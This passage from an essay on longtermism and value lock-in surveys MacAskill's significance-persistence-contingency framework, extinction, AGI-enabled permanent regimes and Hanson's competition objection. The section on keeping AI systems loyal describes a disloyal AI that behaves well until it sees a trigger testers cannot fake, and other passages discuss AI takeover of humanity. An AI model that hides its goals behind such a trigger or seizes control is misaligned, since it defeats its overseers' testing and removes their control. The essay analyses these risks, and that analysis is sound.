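Outcomes could also be similar in value if there is a limit to how good the future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. If no future could be much better than this, most surviving civilisations might come close to the limit, and it would matter little which of them came about. But badness seems to have no such limit, according to the paper, because a hellish future with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. People would still have a strong reason to steer away from terrible steady states, even if all the good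 ones were roughly equal.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* raised another possibility, that space might be divided among so many independent groups that their differences average out. Suppose each territory has an even chance of being governed well. With four territories, the share governed well typically varies by about 25 percentage points across possible futures, but with 10,000 it varies by only half a point. This only removes the effect of luck, so an early change that raised every territory's chance of good government from 50 to 51 per cent would still raise the average share by one point, however many territories there were.

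MacAskill thinks the differences are very large. In Forethought's *Better Futures* series, he uses an example close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and a surviving civilisation can expect a future 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 10). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 90), or 36 times as much. These figures measure the room for improvement rather than how much anyone could achieve, and MacAskill expects improving surviving futures to be harder than preventing catastrophes.

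### Significance, persistence and contingency

Even if two possible steady states differ greatly in value, present choices may have no effect on which one arrives. In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger keller quotes Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley along the path of least resistance, rather than to the captain of a ship. keller shares their belief that technology largely determines history, but is much more worried about the result, because governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may not treat them well. If keller is right on both points, a bad steady state could be close and nobody could prevent it.

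MacAskill describes how much depends on a choice more precisely, using three measures. Significance is how much value a state of affairs adds per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much of that time is due to the choice. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob 2022) illustrates the first two with spending by the city of Oslo. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures would both matter for only one winter, but the vaccines would probably be more significant. Stone sculptures would be more persistent than snow ones.

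MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give formal definitions. Let T be the time for which some feature of the world lasts if a given event happens. Let ΔT and ΔV be the extra time and the extra value due to the event, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then

significance = ΔV/ΔT,

persistence = T,

contingency = ΔT/T.

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV. In their example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The event makes the feature present in all four periods instead of only the middle two. Persistence is 4, and contingency is 1/2 because half of that time is due to the event. Significance is 9/2, the average value of the two added periods. The product is 9, which equals the sum of the 1 and 8 units that the event adds.

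The measures help explain why a steady state can make an early choice more important. Suppose a campaign persuades a world government to protect some right. The protection lasts a million years and makes each year one unit better. If another campaign would have won the same protection a century later, the first one is responsible for only 100 of those years, so its contingency is 0.0001 and it adds 100 units. Now suppose instead that the government was about to close its constitution to amendment forever. Without the first campaign, the right would never have been protected, so contingency is 1 and the campaign adds a million units. Significance and persistence are the same in both cases.

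When the outcome is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues use expected values and expected durations. If the campaign only raised the chance of protection from 50 to 51 per cent just before the constitution closed, the expected duration would rise from 500,000 to 510,000 years. Contingency would be about 2 per cent, and the campaign would add 10,000 units in expectation. This is a hundred times what a successful campaign adds when someone else would have won the same right a century later.

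### An altruist in 1700

A result can depend on people's choices even if no one can deliberately steer it. Baumann's *How can we influence the long-term future?* describes an altruist in 1700 who knows how the industrial revolution will turn out but still cannot steer it.

Suppose she foresees children working in cotton mills and wants to prevent it. She could ask Parliament for a law, but there are no mills yet to regulate, and its members have no reason to believe her. The future mill owners have not been born, so she cannot persuade them. She could found a society to campaign when the time comes, but it would have to keep its purpose for several generations. Knowing what will happen doesn't tell her which of its many causes she could change, and most are out of her reach.

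A more promising option would be to publish the design of a better steam engine. MacAskill argues in a footnote that inventions before the industrial revolution were far from inevitable, so inventing something earlier could bring forward later progress and leave each following generation richer. This would change when the industrial revolution happened, but not necessarily what kind of society it produced.

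Part of her difficulty is that she lives too early. A member of Parliament a century later could vote on a factory law and see whether it worked. People living thirty years before a steady state would be nearer to the outcome, as he was, but most of them would still have no vote on anything decisive. If a few officials and executives settled the matter in private, outsiders might know exactly what those people ought to decide but have no way to influence them.

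The men who wrote the American constitution, by contrast, had the power to write the rules for a new country but could not have known about AI. MacAskill thinks they may still turn out to have shaped the very long run. The liberal values they enshrined have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the values could last far longer. On this account, the framers' power to write the rules mattered more than a correct forecast, although they could also have been unlucky and entrenched something harmful.

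### Knowing which choices help

Powerful people with good intentions can still choose the wrong outcome. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society containing humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If someone is 55 per cent confident that an action will help and 45 per cent confident that it will do equal harm, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if they were certain it would help.

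*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which the right choice depends on the size of the extinction risk. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If survival without a world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 if governments refuse and 95 if they agree, so they should refuse. If the risk were 6 per cent, refusing would be worth only 94, so they should agree. Few people could claim to know such a risk accurately enough to say whether it is 1 per cent or 6 per cent.

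MacAskill responds to this ignorance by aiming for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have a very low risk of existential catastrophe, room for many moral views, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Aiming for viatopia requires less foresight, because people need to recognise a good way of deciding rather than the right decision. But the world government proposed in the example above would make extinction less likely and moral diversity harder to preserve, so someone aiming for viatopia would still have to weigh one against the other.

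### Losing control before the outcome is settled

In a very fast transition, people alive today might lose control long before the steady state begins. The reader who objected to Baumann's optimism about compressed history had this in mind. Suppose AI systems take over most important decisions in 2045, values settle in 2060, and in those fifteen years the AI systems go through as much upheaval as human societies did in the previous thousand years. The steady state arrives soon in calendar time, but people can influence it directly only until 2045. Whatever they achieve must then survive a thousand years' worth of change, and at an ordinary drift rate of 1 per cent a year, almost none of it would last.

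This matters much less if the transfer of control settles the outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the handover of control from humanity to AI, whether voluntary or not, as one of the main moments when lock-in could happen. If the AI systems keep the goals they have in 2045, later upheavals may change a great deal, but not those goals. People would then have the most influence just before the handover, when they decide the systems' goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also point out that people would have selfish reasons to make society more stable before such upheavals began, since they might otherwise lose their power or even their lives.

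The objection is therefore strongest if control passes to successors whose values are still changing. In that case, a steady state only decades away would not make present choices matter much more.

### Whether the state would last

*AGI and Lock-in* notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Someone in 1940 might have expected its values to become permanent if it won the war, but that prediction could also have been wrong. A condition that looks like a steady state but collapses after a century gives the people who shaped it no special influence over the next million years.

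Distance between stars could prevent a future steady state. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argued that one culture might dominate a single star system indefinitely, but could not stay in close enough contact with settlements around other stars to stop them from diverging. This would prevent a uniform interstellar culture, but not a steady state in which each settlement kept its own values or one in which civilisation never left the solar system.

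A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that even an AI with fixed goals would stay the same. It would keep learning about the world, and new evidence might change the meaning of the concepts used to express its goals. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting "persons" might apply the word to different beings after a million years of discoveries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that learning could cause values to drift. They suggest that an institution could consult a copy of the original AI whenever it was unsure what to do, or in the extreme ban any line of thought that might change its values. If they are right, a regime could remain stable by banning such thinking, which is one reason a lasting steady state might be bad.

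### Extinction and what might replace humanity

Extinction seems to meet the conditions more easily than any other steady state, since the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point does as much expected good as saving a million lives.

People can also reduce the risk of extinction, for example by tracking asteroids. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million on tracking those near Earth. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 of this reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10¹⁴ future people, this amounts to 0.05 lives saved, compared with 0.025 for the same sum spent on bednets against malaria. Further spending would save only about 0.00003 lives per $100, because the survey has already found most of the largest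 asteroids. The case for more spending depends on there being many more than 10¹⁴ future people.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that extinction is less special than some longtermists believe. They conclude that preventing it is the one reliable way to influence the distant future, since the effects of other actions fade. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and to a lesser extent whether anyone does.

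Taking both figures as 50 per cent, the chance of some replacement is 75 per cent. If H is the value of a surviving human civilisation and R is the value of a replacement, then preventing extinction is worth

H − 0.75R.

If replacements would be as good as humanity on average, this is a quarter of H, which matches MacAskill's example of a 75 per cent reduction. If they would be worthless, it is all of H, and if they would be a third better than us, it is zero. The long-run case for preventing extinction therefore depends on how good other civilisations would be, as well as on whether civilisation is better than nothing.

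The 75 per cent figure may be too high. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. A catastrophe that destroyed most complex life would leave few species that could replace us, unlike an engineered virus that killed only humans.

People who think that only the presence or absence of civilisation has predictable long-run effects have no long-run reason to prevent AI takeover, because an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same point about what it calls persistence scepticism, the view that the effects of every event short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation will eventually disappear. This view would support work to prevent asteroid impacts but not work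 on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Most people who worry about AI takeover think that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill asks why they should trust this judgement and not similar judgements about which human-led future would be better. One possible answer is that the gap between an AI civilisation and a human one is wider, so it may be easier to say that a civilisation with no concern for anyone's welfare would be bad than to say which of two human governments would lead to a better society after a million years. This answer supports the special concern about AI takeover, but it also implies that people can sometimes predict the long-run value of a future in which civilisation survives, so preventing extinction is not the only way to influence the long-run future for the better.

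How much extinction matters also depends on population ethics, which concerns the value of creating new lives. On a person-affecting view, it is good to improve people's lives but not to create additional happy people. Greaves and colleagues note that extinction would then not be so bad and might even be judged good. A view that gives more weight to bad lives than to good ones could lead to a similar conclusion, as could the belief that future lives will mostly be bad. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. A future with nine units of happiness and one of suffering would then be worth 5 units at the lower weight and −1 at the higher.

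Greaves and colleagues argue that people with these views should still care about the long run, because they can influence which steady state civilisation reaches if it survives, for instance by making it more likely that powerful AI systems have good values. Baumann, who prioritises reducing suffering, would also rather improve the steady states in which civilisation survives than change the chance of extinction. He adds that even someone who thought extinction preferable would be clearly wrong to try to bring it about, because trying would be extremely hostile to people with other values and would probably lead to more conflict.

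## How a lasting steady state could become possible soon

A steady state can last for millions of years only if the things that brought down earlier political orders stop happening. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman group these into four overlapping causes: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. They argue that AGI would make it possible to remove all four, though perhaps only after further years of development.

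### Why no order has lasted

A world government would face no foreign armies and no comparison with other countries, two pressures that can change or end a regime. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. No world government has ever existed, but for most of history nobody had the technology to run one, so its absence so far is only weak evidence that one will never arise.

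Death is a problem for any ruler who wants his policies to outlive him, because his successor may disagree with them. Caplan thinks such successions were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg, who fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders, estimates that ending ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only four years.

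A participant in the forum discussion *against immortality* found this only somewhat reassuring, because the few dictators who would stay in power for a very long time are the ones who matter. If ending ageing gave four dictators out of 100 an extra century each and the other 96 nothing, the average gain would still be four years.

The estimate also assumes that dictators will still face all the other dangers they face now. Ending ageing would lengthen their rule far more if rivals were no longer a danger. Suppose a dictator has a 7 per cent chance each year of being ousted by his rivals and a 3 per cent chance of dying. He rules for 10 years on average, or about 14 if he cannot die. Now suppose better technology cuts the yearly chance of being ousted to 0.1 per cent. He would rule for about 32 years on average if he could still die, and for 1,000 if he could not.

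The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medical progress may be one reason, but dictators may also have become better at holding on to power.

New technology can change which values succeed. Farming brought larger groups together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Upheavals like these would end at technological maturity. They could stop threatening those in power even earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

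Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. A regime whose soldiers were loyal machines would face only the second threat, and no rebels would be strong enough to defeat it if its military lead were large enough.

Karnofsky adds that societies also change because most governments today do not want to keep things as they are. Elected officials are supposed to improve people's lives. He expects improvement to slow eventually, and a government that sees little left to gain from change might decide to preserve what it has.

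### Preserving values without errors

If an institution's founders want it to follow their values for a million years, they have to record those values in enough detail to settle questions they never thought of. Writing does this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing values in minds instead, either emulations of the founders' brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. These minds could answer new questions as they arose.

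The next task is to keep the record intact. Computers can do this by storing information several times and trusting the majority. Suppose each of three copies fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or three of them fail together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent, and with eleven to about four in ten billion. The same trick works for calculations, if several machines perform each part and pass on the most common answer. An error-corrected calculation of w steps needs a number of operations proportional to w log w, so the extra cost stays manageable even for enormous calculations.

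This works only if the failures are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also need copies in distant places. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Ord puts the risk that natural disasters will kill humanity or permanently end civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years would be 37 per cent, and *AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to think that machines would do better. They would not catch diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust can block the sun for years, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

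### Keeping AI systems loyal

Perfect storage does not guarantee stable values, because a mind can store everything correctly and still change its goals as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which experience gradually alters. The same may be true of AGI.

An institution could limit this by giving less power to AI systems that have learned a lot since their last test. It could reset most systems often, and have fresh copies supervise those that need long experience to do their work. For a major decision, it could start many copies of the original AI and present the evidence to each in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, something other than their values would be affecting the decision. The copies could discuss their differences and vote.

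Voting removes random drift, but it doesn't help when the same argument misleads every copy. Suppose this happens in one case in a thousand. A majority vote among three copies would then fail about 0.13 per cent of the time, and adding more copies could not bring the figure below 0.1 per cent. This limit matters over long periods, because an institution needs a yearly chance of fatal drift below about one in ten million to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

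By simulating crises and seeing how its systems behaved, the institution might find shared weaknesses before they did any harm. But a disloyal system might behave well until it received a signal that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think that the institution might also have to read its systems' internal computations, but are unsure how well anyone will be able to do this. Some of these methods would be seriously wrong if used on beings with moral standing, as they acknowledge, but an unscrupulous government might use them anyway.

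With enough loyal AI systems, an institution would no longer depend on people. Machines could run the army, the administration and the power stations, so a general strike would not bring the institution down. It could also eventually afford to watch everyone. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. At that price, one AI guard per person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, or $700 trillion for the whole world, several times what the world economy produced. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $400 per person a year after 30 years.

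To keep civilisation in a steady state, a dominant institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could prevent revolutions and still let people change the government by voting.

### How certain these steps are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that AGI could preserve complex values without losing information, and that an institution with overwhelming power could survive natural disasters and rebellions. They are less sure that people can build AI systems with the intended values and prevent those values from drifting. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift.

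People who wanted to lock in their values would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Its values would only have to be close to those of its makers. Even this could be difficult. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that you can infer little from how a mind was trained about what it will want in other circumstances. If alignment fails, AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up ruling the world, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, so politics would be unlikely to go on as before.

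Their confidence also depends on the length of time, and is highest for a stagnant civilisation lasting millions of years on Earth. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They would put the probability that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more.

So far, this section has covered whether a lasting steady state is feasible. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses only briefly whether anyone will bring one about. One argument is that a society that has not settled can still settle later, whereas one that has settled is unlikely to become unsettled again. If the chance of settling were 0.1 per cent each year, a society would have about a 5 per cent chance of settling within the next 50 years, a 63 per cent chance within 1,000 years and a 99.995 per cent chance within 10,000. This is a good reason to expect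 a steady state eventually, provided the yearly chance does not fall towards zero, but it gives little reason to expect one soon.

A steady state might also come about without much effort. If technology had matured, people no longer died of old age, anyone could easily give AI systems any goal, and no goal made an AI better at gaining power, values might stop changing.

### MacAskill's mechanisms

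In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly but always ends up in one slot. He expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that many of the inventions that could settle history would arrive within years or decades of each other. In Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one in three chance that this acceleration, which he calls an intelligence explosion, will begin within ten years.

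He starts from the institutions that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. A country that wanted to preserve its constitution could train an AI to understand and enforce it, and consult the original version of the AI whenever a dispute arose. This would be like Americans being able to ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. A single country could do this within its borders, and the arrangement could last indefinitely if the country kept a secure share of world power.

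Immortality would let particular people keep power themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a very close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. No successor would denounce him, and nobody around him would want to overthrow him.

Rulers could also choose the values of the people they governed. MacAskill thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers will decide what they want. He thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship would be more likely to sincerely approve of it, because someone had designed them to, than to secretly hate it, as most people imagine. A regime with such citizens would not need mass surveillance.

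Designing new minds could end moral progress even in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views take their place. If morality advances in the same way, it might stop advancing when people can ensure that each new generation agrees with them. This could happen without anyone intending it, because parents and companies might prefer to create beings with values they consider decent.

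People might also make their own minds harder to change. A religious believer could choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence. An activist could adopt a permanent loyalty to one party to impress fellow activists. Some of these changes would remove any desire to reverse them, as when someone chooses both to obey a teacher and to want to keep obeying. This matters for the distant future if the people who make such changes also hold power for a very long time.

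A global concentration of power would remove much of the competition that has changed societies in the past. MacAskill thinks a single dictator would probably be especially bad, because people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator would also never have to defend his moral views against people who disagreed.

The balance of power could also become stable while power remained divided, if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. This might happen in space. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. If whoever arrived first could hold a star system indefinitely, the original division of space might last as long as the stars did. That division would favour whoever was most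 powerful when settlement began if star systems went to the first to arrive, or whoever was richest if they were auctioned.

The last of these mechanisms requires the least ambition from the people involved, because a dictator has to want permanent power, while owners of well-defended star systems would keep them by not giving them away. Secure borders would preserve the division of territory, but the owners' values could still change, so a steady state would also need one of the other mechanisms.

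### Lock-in escape velocity

A government that takes power without being able to last forever can use the time it has to gain more. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to survive for 10 years. During that time, it makes itself very likely to survive for another 20, which it then uses to secure a further 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

A government's chance of lasting depends on how quickly its risk of collapse falls. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in its first 10 years, and each following period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves each period, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, it has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A regime that was merely good at surviving could then have a real chance of permanence, but few governments have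 seen their risk of collapse fall nearly this fast.

On this account, the decisive moment could come well before the technology that makes values permanent. The American founders, for example, will have shaped the distant future if AI eventually enforces institutions based on their values, even though they had no way to make those values permanent themselves.

The founders' example is easier to recognise in hindsight than to imitate. If constitutions always failed at the rate implied by Elkins and colleagues' nineteen-year half-life, only about one in 9,000 would last 250 years. The founders may have done something that lowered the risk, but many others have tried to found a lasting order and failed. Someone trying today would have a much better chance if their order had to survive only 20 years until AGI, rather than 250.

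Ordinary ambition is enough to start the process. MacAskill lists rulers who tried to destroy competing beliefs, from Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, to Stalin and Pol Pot. More moderate leaders might also want to secure their power during a period of rapid change, if only to keep others from getting dangerous new weapons. After ten years of this, they may think it reckless to stop, because a worse group could take over.

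These mechanisms are the reasons for MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to things other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. More than a sixth of the present uncertainty about the value of the future would therefore depend on things like who holds power and what institutions they build. His estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation from separate estimates for each mechanism.

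### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition will keep values changing. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson (2021) responds to a scenario from Karnofsky in which a government rules over digital people in a virtual world. The virtual world resets to an earlier state whenever something the government wants to keep, such as who is in charge, is about to change.

Hanson objects that this treats digital people as though they had no work to do. He expects them to do almost all work, including building and maintaining the computers they run on. Their tools and methods would change quickly, so a government that replaced its workers with copies from an earlier generation would have a workforce trained for equipment that no longer existed. He calls this "crazy expensive". Spies and censorship are expensive too, and governments that avoided these expenses would outcompete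 those that didn't. He thinks many totalitarian states have already been outcompeted in this way.

Fast growth would make even a small slowdown matter. Suppose a free economy doubles in size every 30 days, while a tightly controlled one takes 33. If they start at the same size, the free economy will be about twice as large after one year and 46 times as large after five.

Hanson allows two exceptions. A government of the whole civilisation would have no competitors, and a smaller government could ignore its competitors if defence took far fewer resources than attack. He says he worries about both cases.

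In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson also denies that immortality would keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software need not die either, but it "consistently rots", and people change their minds over a lifetime. Hanson thinks MacAskill conflates two ways values could stop changing. One is a takeover by a single power with stable values, and the other is evolution, in which competition continues until the fittest values prevail. He considers a takeover plausible only if one AI rapidly became more capable than the rest of the world combined, which he doubts will happen. Even then, he expects the winner to face alien competitors in about a billion years.

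The point about software is a good argument that perfect copying isn't enough, since a program can remain identical, bit for bit, and still stop working because everything around it has changed. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes to keep consulting the original mind and, if necessary, to stop the surroundings from changing. Both remedies take resources, which Hanson says would put an institution at a disadvantage against competitors. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution already has no serious competitors, and Hanson accepts that such an institution could spare the resources. He therefore disagrees with them more about whether a dominant power is likely to exist than about what it could do.

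### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky accepts that technology is less likely to end military competition than to end the other sources of change, but he gives three reasons why military competition might end anyway. A group that develops AI that automates research even a few months before anyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and use it to take control of the Earth. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy instead. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

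He adds, in a comment below Hanson's post, that a reset need not erase everything. A government could restore its citizens' minds but keep the results of their research, so less would be lost. Workers would still have to relearn their jobs, so this only partly answers Hanson. A stronger reply is that some features of society take very few resources to preserve. Hanson himself gives the example of fixing the colour of everyone's virtual wallpaper. An official religion or a ruling dynasty may be more like the wallpaper than like a world in which nobody works, since countries with very different beliefs have often been about equally rich and powerful. If so, competition would eliminate only the values that hindered production or war.

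Karnofsky divides possible futures into chosen lock-in, predictable competition and true dynamism. If Hanson is right that competition will continue, that would not guarantee true dynamism. Karnofsky thinks Hanson's picture of the future points to predictable competition, in which values would still settle, but without anyone having chosen them.

Karnofsky argues that if the three futures were equally likely and this century determined which one came about, then establishing even true dynamism would be one of the most important events in history, because either of the other futures could have happened instead. The case for acting early depends on people being able to influence the result. If competition will prevail whatever anyone does now, Hanson's objection greatly weakens that case, even though a steady state would still arrive.

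### Could competition choose the outcome?

The rise of farming is an example of competition leading to an outcome few people would have chosen. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

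Assadi argues that only three things could prevent a similar outcome in the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If all three are necessary in this sense, the chance that competition will decide the future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

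For example, with probabilities of 60, 60 and 50 per cent, the answer is 18 per cent. For three equal probabilities to bring it down to 1 per cent, one would have to be about 78 per cent confident at each step that the safeguard will exist if the earlier ones do not. These figures assume that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first.

Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Countries can keep some practices that put them at a disadvantage, partly because they are far richer than they need to be to survive. Technology also changes so fast that the most competitive institutions have little time to spread before conditions change again. Assadi points out that they would have enough time if technological progress slowed or stopped. Technological maturity could therefore make it easier for a dominant power to keep its values and harder for anyone else to keep theirs.

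Coordination could work without a world government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along by one each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Both *AGI and Lock-in* and MacAskill suggest that rival countries might build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. It would be hard for each country to trust the code. In 2015, a programming competition asked people to write software for nuclear weapons inspections that looked sound but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would have let a country claim it had dismantled weapons that it had kept.

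Recent work has not settled how much of the future's value competition would destroy. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good values may be unable to compete with "locust-like" ones, which seek growth and power for their own sake, even if people solve the technical problem of alignment. Someone who cares about beauty or preventing suffering will use some resources for those ends, which leaves less for expansion than a locust would have. One commenter guessed that ignoring this problem completely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, and thought that serious countermeasures would be necessary if space did not favour defenders strongly enough.

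In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge questions whether fierce competition among AI systems would strip away all values. People who worry about this assume that any value other than reproduction or power is a handicap, but some may not be. Farming changed much about how people lived, but farmers still loved their children and made music.

A reader of Forethought's summary raised Hanson's objection again, asking why natural selection would not operate among immortal rulers with conflicting values. Strong defences would stop the rulers from conquering one another, but the faster-growing ones could still claim more of the unoccupied territory, so selection could continue until none was left. The final division of space would then partly reflect who had cared most about expanding.

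In a later post, *Directed Culture Trials*, Hanson warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt their cultures that do not depend on mass death and fragmentation. If he is right, a civilisation could decline before any power became secure enough to settle its values.

Hanson does not conclude that someone should take control of competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he objects to MacAskill's hope for a long period of worldwide reflection, protected by rules that would stop any country or ideology from dominating. Any body strong enough to enforce such rules would also be strong enough to impose its own values, and Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under it than under open competition. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to avoid both a locust-like future and a permanent regime, because two of the three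 safeguards Assadi identifies require powers that could be used to create such a regime. The third, a strong advantage for defenders, does not require such powers, but nobody knows whether the laws of physics favour defenders that strongly.

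## What the limits to economic growth show about how near a plateau is

Even if a lasting steady state is feasible, it could be thousands of years away. One argument that it is closer is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for only a couple of centuries, and cannot do so for much longer because output would soon reach physically absurd levels. If so, people alive today belong to a brief and unusual period, and what they do might determine what comes afterwards.

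### More than one world economy per atom

In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) considered a world economy that doubles every 15 years. Over 10,000 years it would double 667 times and become 10²⁰⁰ times as large. Our galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, and the next large one is too far away to reach in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support 10¹³⁰ economies the size of today's, or about 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Slower growth only postpones the problem. In *This is the Dream Time*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that an economy doubling just once a century would still grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years.

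MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, credits Hanson and repeats the calculation with growth of 2 per cent a year, well below the present world rate of about 3.5 per cent. He says that after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times present-day GDP for every atom in the galaxy. The growth factor is

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10⁸⁶,

so his figure implies a galaxy of about 10⁶⁷ atoms. Other estimates are higher. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom and gets 5.4 × 10⁶⁹. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use a lower mass, of which only 6.5 per cent is ordinary matter, and this works out at about 10⁶⁸ atoms. With these counts, the answer is between 2 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ economies per atom, so MacAskill's figure seems to be 10 to 500 times too high.

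The error hardly matters, because an economy growing at 2 per cent a year grows tenfold every 116 years, so even a 500-fold mistake moves the date by only about 300 years. Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, which is several of today's world economies per atom on any of these estimates.

Energy and computing would reach their limits sooner. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) collects several such calculations by physicists. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) calculates that the heat from growing energy use would eventually make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable, whatever the energy source.

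| Limit | Assumed growth | Time until growth must stop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation possible anywhere in the reachable universe | Computing power doubles every 2 years | At most 600 years | Center on Long-Term Risk |
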